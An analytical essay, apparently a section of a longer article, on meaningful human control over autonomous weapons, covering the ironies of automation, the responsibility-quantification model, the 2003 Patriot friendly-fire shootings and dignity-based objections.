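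A *will-offloading system* leads people to hand over the decision. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to military staff. If a person trusts the software more than their own judgement, their approval adds very little human control, even if they approve every strike. An off-the-loop weapon at level 5 could then be under better human control than a system at level 2 or 3, which reverses the order of Sharkey's list.

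Wood argues that releasing a weapon differs from using targeting software, even though somebody sets the software's parameters just as a commander sets a weapon's. A person who releases a weapon must think through the whole engagement beforehand, because nobody can correct it later. Someone using targeting software gets the machine's recommendation first, and it affects everything they think afterwards.

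The reply is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave that only a comparison of the two groups could establish. A busy commander might accept the manufacturer's default settings without reading them, and so hand over the decision before release. An analyst who picks a target and only then uses the software to check for errors has kept the decision. The distinction seems to depend more on how people use a machine than on what kind of machine it is. Wood partly agrees, since he says design and training affect whether targeting software replaces its user's will.

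Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a procedure that would make thoughtless acceptance less likely. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. In an *advance control directive*, commanders would authorise a weapon's future actions after working with it extensively in training and simulation. Engineers would slow down simulations of a system that acts in milliseconds, and speed up those of an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks, so that people could judge each at a human pace.

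A directive set in advance lets a commander think carefully about operations that move too fast or too slowly for careful thought while they are under way. But unlike a patient's advance directive, a commander's directive governs what happens to other people. Doctors and relatives can also interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens, whereas nobody is with an off-the-loop weapon to interpret the commander's.

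### A ban in disguise?

Wood calls some versions of meaningful human control "bans in disguise". If all weapons must be under such control, and it requires a human decision in each attack, then nobody may use a weapon that chooses its own targets after release. Human Rights Watch says openly that only a prohibition can guarantee the control it wants, so the word "disguise" is a little unfair to it. Wood acknowledges that such groups campaign publicly for a ban. He objects to presenting a condition that no off-the-loop weapon could meet as guidance for using such weapons.

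The charge is stronger when it concerns weapons that hardly anyone wants to ban, such as the Phalanx and other missile defences. Wood adds the examples of software that defends computer networks and munitions that release several warheads at separate targets. If each warhead's strike counts as an individual attack, nobody can judge each one as it happens.

Roff and Moyes can answer part of this. They accept that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, so a crew that switches on a Phalanx against a group of missiles may have ordered a single attack. They also allow for systems that act faster than people, as long as a person, a process or another system can intervene in time.

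They admit that nobody has defined an individual attack in practical terms, so it is unclear how long one may last or how far apart its targets may be. The Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon, can fly over an area for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars to destroy. Requiring a human decision in each attack permits much of what Wood defends if one order can cover everything a weapon does in nine hours, but it prohibits the Phalanx if each order can cover only a single target.

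The law doesn't clearly settle when an attack starts. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes two interpretations. Under one of them, an attack starts whenever the weapon detects or selects a target, so a long mission could contain many attacks that nobody ordered separately.

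Boulanin and colleagues prefer the other interpretation, in which the attack starts when somebody activates the weapon. From that moment, anyone or anything in the area that matches the weapon's target description is in danger, much as a mine endangers people from the time a soldier lays it. One order could then cover the whole nine hours, but the duties that come with an attack would also last that long, including the duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it if the target turns out not to be military. A commander could say that recalling the weapon wasn't feasible, but only because the commander chose a weapon that nobody could recall.

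The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans make them sound. Roff, Moyes and Wood all accept that one human order may lead to several strikes, and Roff wrote in 2024 that meaningful human control had never meant direct physical control over weapons. The two sides still disagree about how much time, space and variety one order can cover before the person who gave it no longer knows enough to judge the result.

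### What can change after release

A commander's judgement about an attack might be correct when the weapon is released but wrong by the time it strikes. A house is a lawful target while enemy soldiers are using it, but may stop being one when they leave. A soldier can surrender in a few seconds, and enemy forces can move a radar next to a school while a Harpy is already in the air.

Wood replies that this is true of every weapon, because circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight. He accepts that commanders will probably need more precautions as the time and distance between release and impact grow, but denies that distance itself removes control. He points out that armies lawfully use anti-tank mines, which may lie in place for a long time before a target sets them off.

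He is right that there is no point at which control suddenly ends. But a bullet is in flight for a second or two and a Harpy for hours, and much more can change before the Harpy strikes. Many states have also banned *anti-personnel* mines by treaty, which supports the other side. Anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines both stay in place until something sets them off, but a heavy vehicle is much more likely to be military than a person on foot.

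Boulanin and colleagues make a similar distinction. A warship or an incoming missile is military by nature and will probably remain so throughout a short mission, so a commander can reasonably rely on a judgement made beforehand. A bridge is a military target only while its use or location makes it one, so somebody has to keep checking whether it still is.

#### Weapons that go on learning

Limits set before release work only if the commander's understanding of the weapon remains accurate. Wood therefore excludes weapons that learn during a mission. His argument doesn't cover the machines that worried Matthias, whose behaviour depends on what they have learned since they were built.

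The ICRC post does cover them. A reader objected that programmers can't control what a machine will learn later, and the author replied that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and test the software to ensure that any new behaviour stayed within legal and ethical limits. This would be a good answer if such tests were possible. The author left open whether developers must anticipate every change, and whether lawyers would have to review each significant new behaviour or only the learning process. It is much easier to check a limit on where a weapon may go than a limit on what it may learn to recognise as a tank.

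The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that when a weapon learns, humans have less control over it but don't necessarily lose control entirely. How much loss of control is acceptable depends on whether the weapon can update itself during the mission, how powerful it is, how far it can reach and how close civilians are. More is acceptable for a small drone that travels a few kilometres over trenches, long after the civilians have left, than for one that searches a city.

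Miller also counts what is at stake as a factor, such as whether a country is fighting for its survival. This fits badly with the other factors, because a desperate war might justify accepting less control but doesn't give the commander more of it. Miller concludes that states should prohibit off-the-loop weapons, though some on-the-loop weapons may be acceptable under strict conditions.

Even software that follows fixed rules can have unpredictable results because, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, the same output has different consequences in different surroundings. In the harvest example, the weapon did exactly what its designers intended, and the mistake was about the farmers.

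#### Users who act in good faith

Wood assumes that states and armed forces are trying to obey the law. If they aren't, he says, no rule about control will matter, so there is little point in discussing one.

This dismisses the problem too quickly, because many people are neither conscientious nor determined to break the law. An officer under pressure may sincerely decide that a 12-hour mission is safe, when someone with less to gain would have allowed only two hours. When limits are set before release, much depends on the judgement of the person who wants to use the weapon, and outsiders can't easily see which settings that person chose.

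A rule requiring human approval has a similar weakness, since the same drone may have one mode that waits for approval and another that doesn't. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore add duties to share information and procedures for verifying that states comply. They think national rules aren't enough, partly because governments can change them. They note that the Pentagon's directive allowed senior officials to override its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

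### Control that depends on the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject requiring the same level of human control for all weapons. They criticise a Dutch government proposal that treats control at the planning stage as sufficient, because it would let a weapon search for targets for hours among civilians. But they think prohibiting all autonomy would ban missile defences that nobody has seriously challenged.

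They ask instead what people are there to do. A person should catch errors that the machine's safeguards miss, be someone a court can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. The level of control needed depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, so their rules have an "if–then" form. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and its surroundings are orderly enough, then a person must supervise it and be able to override it.

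By default, a person must select the target or choose among suggested targets. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses:

| Weapon and use | Lowest level of control |
|---|---|
| No agreed exception | A person chooses the target (levels 1 and 2) |
| Planned attack on a target that people selected earlier | A person confirms that nothing relevant has changed (level 3) |
| Attack on people or occupied vehicles, in a place such as a desert or the high seas with no civilians present | A person approves the target (level 3) |
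| Purely defensive use against objects | A person supervises and can veto (level 4) |

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat a weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm as a reason for more human control. They do not normally accept level 5, even with limits set in advance, which they call "boxed autonomy". They make exceptions when the limits on time and space are so tight that people can reliably trace the choice of target to a human decision. For example, they count it as level 1 when a commander fires several missiles at one particular line of tanks and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank, because the commander has in effect chosen the targets.

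They judge the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. The operator believes there are valid targets in the box but hasn't chosen any. They call this a borderline case but still would not make it an exception. An earlier Brimstone could only operate this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

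Wood's anti-tank weapon would fail this test too. It attacks vehicles with people inside, so somebody would have to approve each target, even in an empty desert. Wood would ask whether the commander had set good enough limits. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, the weapon may not operate without a person's approval until states agree otherwise. This default is safer for weapons nobody has thought of yet, but if states can't agree on an exception, it may rule out a weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians than the available alternatives.

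Boulanin and colleagues don't assign a fixed level to each case. They distinguish three kinds of control, which commanders should combine:

- **Limits on the weapon**, such as its target types, area, duration and explosive power, and a fail-safe that stops it if something goes wrong.
- **Control of the surroundings**, for example by declaring an exclusion zone at sea, or by putting up fences and warnings on land.
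- **Supervision**, so that people can watch the weapon and intervene.

Human supervision, limits on the weapon and limits on its surroundings can partly make up for one another. Nobody can usefully approve each shot against a large group of incoming missiles, so the crew needs tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. A weapon that searches for people needs supervision in all circumstances, because limits can't ensure that nobody will surrender. For other weapons, supervision seems unnecessary only in the most static and predictable conditions.

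Unlike Wood, they hold that control at an earlier stage cannot replace control at the point of use, because the law requires a judgement about a specific attack in its actual circumstances. Better sensors and narrower target descriptions can support that judgement but don't make it. Some experts at the 2019 workshop behind the report thought technology might one day overcome this problem, but they agreed with the others that, at a minimum, users should have all three kinds of control.

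In the harvest example, the commander relied only on limits on the weapon and the hour. Troops could also have warned the farmers and closed the roads, and an operator watching a video link could have called off the mission when ten tractors appeared. If the enemy jammed the link at that moment, the operator could not intervene. The weapon should therefore have a fail-safe, set by the commander before release, that makes it stop attacking and return when it loses contact.

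## What people contribute when they supervise an automated system

A person who can approve or veto each step affects the result only if they sometimes decide differently from the machine, and improves it only if they are right often enough when they do. An operator with a video link who sees ten tractors where the commander expected one can overrule the machine and improve the result. If the operator's screen shows only the machine's conclusions, the operator has little basis for disagreeing with them. A rule that puts a person in or on the loop therefore does not determine how much that person contributes, which depends on what they know, how skilled and attentive they are, and how much time they have.

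### The ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators slow and unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are badly placed to do either.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

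The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a machine in seconds must act without that knowledge.

Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

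The most serious irony is that when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't reliably tell which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The operator can judge only whether a decision looks broadly acceptable.

That last argument is a little too strong as a general rule. A person who performs worse than a machine on average may do better in a few recognisable situations, such as when a sensor is visibly covered in mud. Bainbridge's remedies also depend on people being able to contribute something. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, training them on simulators, and designing machines so that their failures are obvious. Without such a design, automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct.

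### Calculating the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes. They call this quantity "causal responsibility", though "human share" is a simpler name. It differs from blame, but people and courts usually consider it when deciding whom to blame.

Their example is a weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target, while a person decides whether to attack. The calculation needs four inputs:

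- how common targets are;
- how well the machine tells targets from non-targets;
- how well the person does so, using different information; and
- how bad it is to attack a non-target compared with missing a target.

The formula uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If an event has several possible results with probabilities *p*, its entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. If *X* is the person's decision and *Y* is the machine's classification, then:

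human share = H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*)

The denominator is the uncertainty about what the person will do. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. The share is 0 if the person always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the person's decisions are unrelated to the machine's classifications.

#### A person who presses the button and changes almost nothing

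In one of Douer and Meyer's numerical examples, a fifth of all objects are targets, and attacking a non-target is two thirds as bad as missing a target. Suppose the machine has a sensitivity of 3 and the person a sensitivity of 1. When shown one target and one non-target, the machine would pick out the target 98% of the time, and the person would do so 76% of the time.

Out of 10,000 objects, the machine flags 2,030 as targets, and 1,759 of those are targets. A flag raises the chance that an object is a target from 20% to 87%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 3%. A rational person who knows this needs very strong evidence of their own to disagree with the machine. They attack three objects that it did not flag and refuse to attack 15 that it did.

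The entropy of the person's decisions is 0.725 bits, of which 0.016 remain once the machine's classifications are known. The human share is 0.016 divided by 0.725, or about 2%, even though the person pressed the button for all 2,018 attacks. Their decisions reduced the number of non-targets attacked from 271 to 262. The first two rows of the table show this case, and the other two show cases with different priorities.

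| Calculated example | Targets attacked, of 2,000 | Non-targets attacked, of 8,000 | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1,759 | 271 | 0% |
| Person with the same priorities decides | 1,756 | 262 | 2% |
| Person who weighs wrongful attacks ten times as heavily decides | 1,200 | 81 | 35% |
| Machine reset to that person's priorities, nobody decides | 1,315 | 38 | 0% |

In the third row, the person is no better at recognising targets but cares much more about sparing non-targets than the machine's designers did, and refuses more than a third of the flagged objects. Douer and Meyer found the same pattern. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, the human share is below 10% if their decision thresholds are similar, and between 40% and 50% if the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. So a veto may matter most when people disagree with the machine's designers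 about how serious each kind of error is.

But the person in the third row would do better to change the machine's threshold. In the last row, the machine attacks more targets and fewer than half as many non-targets, because the better classifier now makes the decisions with a threshold that reflects the person's priorities. The formula gives a human share of zero because nobody influences any single decision. It leaves out the control over the outcome that the person gains by choosing the threshold, since it measures only their part in the actions.

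A high share isn't necessarily good, either, because the formula counts every departure from the machine's advice as a human contribution, including bad ones. Somebody who ignored the machine and tossed a coin for each object would have a share of 1.

Douer and Meyer also assume that the person is rational, knows exactly how reliable the machine is, and has as much time as they need. On these assumptions, a person in the loop and a person on the loop have the same share, because both choose whether the attack happens. The difference could be large with a real crew. If the operator is distracted, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, while one that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead.

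The share is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show how much a person contributed to a particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds separate measures for that purpose, two of which apply to a single past event.

### Do people behave as the formula predicts?

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the formula in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted items into two categories with help from classification systems of differing quality. The researchers compared the calculated human share with the share in participants' actual decisions and with how much they felt they had contributed.

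The calculated share correlated strongly with both. People who contributed little mostly seemed to know it, which counts against the idea that approving a machine's decisions always gives people an illusion of control. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a very good system. They relied on the system too little, and their larger part in the decisions worsened the results.

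This is the opposite of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The person in the 2% example follows the machine in 99.8% of cases but isn't biased, because disagreeing more often would have produced worse results by that person's own standards. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove automation bias. To show it, a researcher needs cases in which the machine was wrong and the person had the information and time to find out.

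People probably perform better in these experiments than they would in practice, because a simple laboratory task gives them a good chance to learn how reliable a system is. Somebody who supervises a machine that fails once a year has far fewer failures to learn from, and may have stopped watching it by the time it fails.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Official investigators examined both of the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The system's computers classify what the radar detects and, according to MIT Technology Review, display the results as icons on a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, had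 argued in the early 1990s against relying on automatic mode.

#### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent a coded signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves, and received no reply. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired and killed both people in the Tornado.

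The crew could have held fire, and the inquiry concluded that the system would then probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the aircraft had been a missile.

They also had almost nothing to check the symbol against. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, covering types from all over the world and not just those Iraq was thought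 to have.

The inquiry listed these among eight groups of contributory factors. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules and acted in "perceived self-defense". Both findings are consistent with the crew having very little control over the outcome. They decided whether to fire, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

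#### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers readied. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, the extra human step of readying the launchers caused the first available one to fire at once, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

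The official account differs somewhat. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a Central Command summary that says the command centre had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that the staff did mean to fire. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that nobody was disciplined. On either account, several people could have stopped the shot. The agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence if the same interference had affected both, though it may have looked like confirmation.

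An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and that the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do.

#### Too many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Over 30 days, the Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. The board judged that a largely automatic procedure might suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

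Suppose the system recognised every real missile and mistook a friendly aircraft for one on only one sortie in 10,000. It would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew that knew this would have good reason to hesitate, unlike a crew trained for a massive attack, in which almost every alarm is real.

Patriot crews also experienced the ironies Bainbridge described. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley recalls a general describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

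### Feeling in control of a car

Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar job, and researchers can make the automation fail without hurting anyone. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car maintained its own speed while overtaking slower traffic on a two-lane road. On every automated drive, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision.

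Each driver completed four drives with each of two kinds of steering. With *shared control*, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. With *traded control*, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, and resumed about a second after the driver let go.

Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster with shared control and kept further from a collision. The researchers detected reactions slightly differently in the two modes, which may account for some of the difference in reaction time. Still, the result suggests that people catch failures sooner when they keep steering, as Bainbridge would have expected.

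After each drive, the participants rated how much control they felt they had. Drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.01), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This may be because a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which drivers notice themselves making. But this was one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, and 15 independent tests would have about a one in five chance of producing a result that strong by luck.

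The only one of the 15 predictions that held was that drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions (−0.34, p = 0.001). That link is much less likely to be due to chance. But the automation followed a path recorded in advance and did not adapt to any driver. Drivers who felt understood had met little resistance, but the car had not responded to their reasons, which the tracking condition requires it to do.

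A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people can do. The participants were 23 to 36 years old, came from one university, and knew that the automation might fail, which it did eight times in about 14 minutes of driving. Ordinary drivers may go for months without a failure, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well they would keep watching.

### Can design raise both automation and control?

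In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a list of ten levels, from full human control to full automation. On such a scale, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the list "mind-limiting" and replaces it with two dimensions, one for automation and one for human control. A system can be high or low on either, and Shneiderman recommends that designers aim for high levels of both.

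*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI work together, gives an "auto-pilot" for writing as an example of high automation and low human control. The F-22's collision avoidance system is arguably high in both, because it flies the whole recovery but the pilot chooses the minimum altitude. Xu (2026) adopts these two dimensions in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* and treats too much automation and too much human control as separate risks.

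The political theorist Elke Schwarz is more pessimistic, arguing that such systems shape the judgement of the people who use them. If so, a designer can't simply add a person as an independent check, because the person's sense of what is normal, urgent or suspicious comes partly from the machine. A better interface might even make this worse by making the machine's presentation of a situation feel natural.

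Shneiderman is right that more automation doesn't have to mean less control. In the calculated example, resetting the machine's threshold gave people more of what they wanted while they did less. The Delft experiment also supports this, since drivers with the same automated steering reacted faster or slower depending on how they shared the wheel with it.

Schwarz's argument is about where people's priorities and suspicions come from, which Shneiderman's dimensions don't address. The person who resets the threshold must have a view about wrongful attacks that didn't come from the machine. The Patriot crews illustrate her worry. Years of training had taught them to see the sky as the system classified it, and a symbol on a screen was enough to make them mistake a friendly aircraft for an attack. The drivers who felt understood by a fixed recording are a milder example.

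The disagreement could be tested. If Schwarz is right, people who form their own judgement before they see the machine's should catch more of its errors than people who see its answer first. If the order makes no difference, better displays and controls may be all that supervisors need.

### When a human check helps

Approval works best as a safeguard when the person knows something the machine doesn't. Suppose the machine and the person in the calculated example are equally good at recognising targets, each with a sensitivity of 1.5, but use different information. The machine alone would attack 1,077 targets and 641 non-targets. With the person deciding, the system would attack 1,315 targets and 516 non-targets, and the human share would be 64%. If the person could only veto attacks, they would reduce the number of non-targets attacked from 641 to 286, but would also veto 93 attacks on targets.

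A person's second opinion is useful because the person has different information from the machine. If both relied on the same radar picture, the person would tend to repeat the machine's mistakes, and the second opinion would be much less useful.

Riggs (2004) reports in *Blue On Blue* that a contractor's shout kept one Patriot unit from mistakenly firing on a Navy F-18. The incident shows that a crew can overrule the system in time if somebody recognises the error and speaks up. A single incident can't show how often such checks succeed, and a shot that nobody fired may never reach an official report.

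Human checks can also make results worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Douer and Meyer warn that a person whose approval changes almost nothing may still take the legal blame when the machine fails, and may blame themselves as well.

An organisation can find out which of these is happening by recording what the machine would have done alone, comparing it with what the machine and the person did together, and counting how often the person was right to disagree. A record that somebody approved every decision contains none of this information.

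After the shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the Patriot's software, displays and training. All three changes are necessary. According to Hawley, automatic mode gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement, so even an alert and well-informed crew could do little.

Training may be the most expensive of the three. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at intervening. About 60 Patriot units took part in the 2003 invasion and faced a total of nine ballistic missiles, so most crews would have had little or no experience of a real engagement. They had to learn from exercises, which the British inquiry found had concentrated on recognising threats and not on identifying false alarms.

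## Whether control over results is enough

A person who checks a machine's decisions is useful if they catch its errors. Suppose an autonomous weapon made so few errors that human checks only worsened the results. It would attack what its commander lawfully intended to attack, and spare everyone else, more reliably than soldiers could. Anyone who still wanted a human to decide would need a reason other than better results. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, the political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022) finds it hard to see how a machine could ever judge who counts as a combatant, but he makes a similar assumption to separate objections to inaccurate weapons from objections to autonomous ones.

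### Dignity

One such reason is that nobody should be killed by a process in which no person considers them. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) summarises an August 2017 discussion of this dignity argument with independent experts. Earlier debates about banning weapons such as blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines focused on what the weapons did to people. The dignity argument also concerns how the decision to use force is made, so it would apply even to a weapon that killed only lawful targets.

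According to the report, the problem is that the commander's instruction describes a type of target but doesn't identify a particular person. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, told diplomats in 2016 that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". He objected that such weapons can't consider whether there is an alternative.

The law of war already allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, so the argument must depend on combatants having some further protection. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, interprets it as a claim about moral rights that the law of war doesn't cover.

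#### Artillery, mines and bombers

The usual reply is that with familiar weapons, nobody considers the individual victim either. Leveringhaus compares the autonomous weapon to a mortar. A soldier who fires a shell towards enemy positions kills whoever is near where it lands, without choosing that person over someone 50 metres away. With an autonomous weapon, a human likewise decides to attack enemy combatants, and the machine only determines which ones. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none do.

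A critic could answer that the mortar crew at least understands what it means to die. Leveringhaus replies by pointing to NATO's bombing campaign in the Kosovo war, in which pilots at 15,000 feet released bombs on coordinates and never saw the people below. He doubts that the pilots were thinking mainly about the value of human life.

In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an ICRC blog post written in a personal capacity, the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop asks what "dignity" means in this argument. If it means the value of beings who can make their own choices, every weapon that kills people is incompatible with it. If it means the high rank of human beings, perhaps only another human may kill one. But then a death caused by an animal or a virus would also violate dignity, which Pop finds implausible. This comparison seems weak, because nobody ordinarily sends a virus, while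 the complaint about the weapon is directed at the people who chose to send it.

The comparison with artillery is better, though a mortar crew fires at a place where it believes there are soldiers now, and the shell lands soon afterwards. Mines are closer to autonomous weapons because the people who lay them don't know who will set them off or when. The ICRC also makes this comparison. It helps defenders of autonomous weapons less because a treaty bans anti-personnel mines, but critics can't cite the ban as a success for the argument from dignity, since it was mainly a response to the harm that mines do to civilians.

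*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes a further obstacle for supporters of a ban, which is that they haven't agreed on any property that only autonomous weapons have, that all of them share, and that always violates dignity. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would need something like this. But an objection can be sound even if it also applies to mines and high-altitude bombing. The comparison with artillery therefore shows that people who accept the dignity argument have to object to more than autonomous weapons, and some of them may be willing to.

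*Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly and without medical care. If autonomous weapons killed instantly, dignity might count in their favour. This argument concerns how people die, while the ICRC's report concerns how somebody decided to kill them. A person could care about both and have to weigh them against each other.

The dignity argument seems strongest where a human would have considered the victim. A sniper may watch one soldier for several minutes and notice that he is carrying a wounded friend. Replacing the sniper with a machine removes that consideration, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes, but it is hard to say what consideration victims lose when a machine replaces a barrage of shells.

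### The value of deciding for oneself

People may also value making decisions themselves, whatever the results. Surveys about weapons don't easily reveal this. *Beyond Killer Robots (2026)*, a study of nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking whether people agree with three statements, such as that the use of lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. The statements don't mention how well the weapons perform, so someone who agrees may be picturing a weapon that kills the wrong people. The study acknowledges that the statements are less suited to measuring opposition that depends on results.

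Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, tested the trade-off directly, though in finance and dating. In each of three experiments, about 210 people compared an algorithm with a human expert. The researchers randomly varied two features of each:

- **The result.** In the financial experiments, the expected return was either 3% or 21%. In the dating experiment, the accuracy of the match was either 75% or 95%.
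- **The final say.** Either the participant received advice and could reject it, or the algorithm or expert made the decision for them.

This produced 16 combinations, and each participant saw one. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). One financial experiment was hypothetical, while the other gave participants £1 of real money to invest. The table shows how the average preference changed with what the algorithm offered.

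| Experiment | Algorithm's result: better / worse | Participant's final say over the algorithm: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 5.0 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 3.5 |
| Investment of £1 | 5.1 / 3.1 | No significant difference |
| Imagined dating service | 4.2 / 2.9 | 4.4 / 2.7 |

When money was at stake, people cared a lot about the return and little, if at all, about having a say. In dating, having a say mattered somewhat more than accuracy. People weighed what the human expert offered in a similar way.

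The contrast between money and romance may be partly due to the size of the improvements offered. A return of 21% is seven times as large as one of 3%, whereas 95% accuracy is only about a quarter better than 75%. Participants might have given up their say over a date for a larger improvement, or kept their say over their money if the improvement had been smaller. The experiments also don't show whether participants valued making the decision for its own sake or as a safeguard. Someone who wants to approve a date may think they know their own taste better than the matchmaker does.

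Schaap and colleagues also found little sign that people preferred a human to an algorithm just because it was human. The average preference was close to the middle of the scale in both financial experiments, and leaned slightly towards the human expert for dating. Participants valued having a say themselves, which a human expert can take away as easily as an algorithm can. The people whom a weapon attacks have no say, whether a human or an algorithm makes the decision. So the experiments give some support to letting people make decisions about their own lives, but hardly any to requiring that a human decide whether to kill someone else.

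A reader of Pop's blog post suggested that soldiers who leave killing to a program give up their dignity. Soldiers could reasonably feel this way. But if the machine gets better results, letting soldiers decide for the sake of their self-respect would leave other people worse off, and some of them would die. Deciding for oneself is a good reason to accept a worse date or a lower return, because the person who decides also bears most of the consequences.

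### Whose control increases

One person may gain control over outcomes while another loses control over actions. A weapon that carries out lawful orders more reliably will probably also carry out unlawful ones more reliably.

Leveringhaus argues that the ability to refuse an order distinguishes human agency in war. Soldiers have often chosen not to shoot enemies they had orders to kill. An autonomous weapon that has identified a target will attack it, so nobody can revise the decision at the last moment. Leveringhaus is mainly thinking of the enemy soldier who might have lived. Killing that soldier may be permissible, but pity or mercy can still make it better not to.

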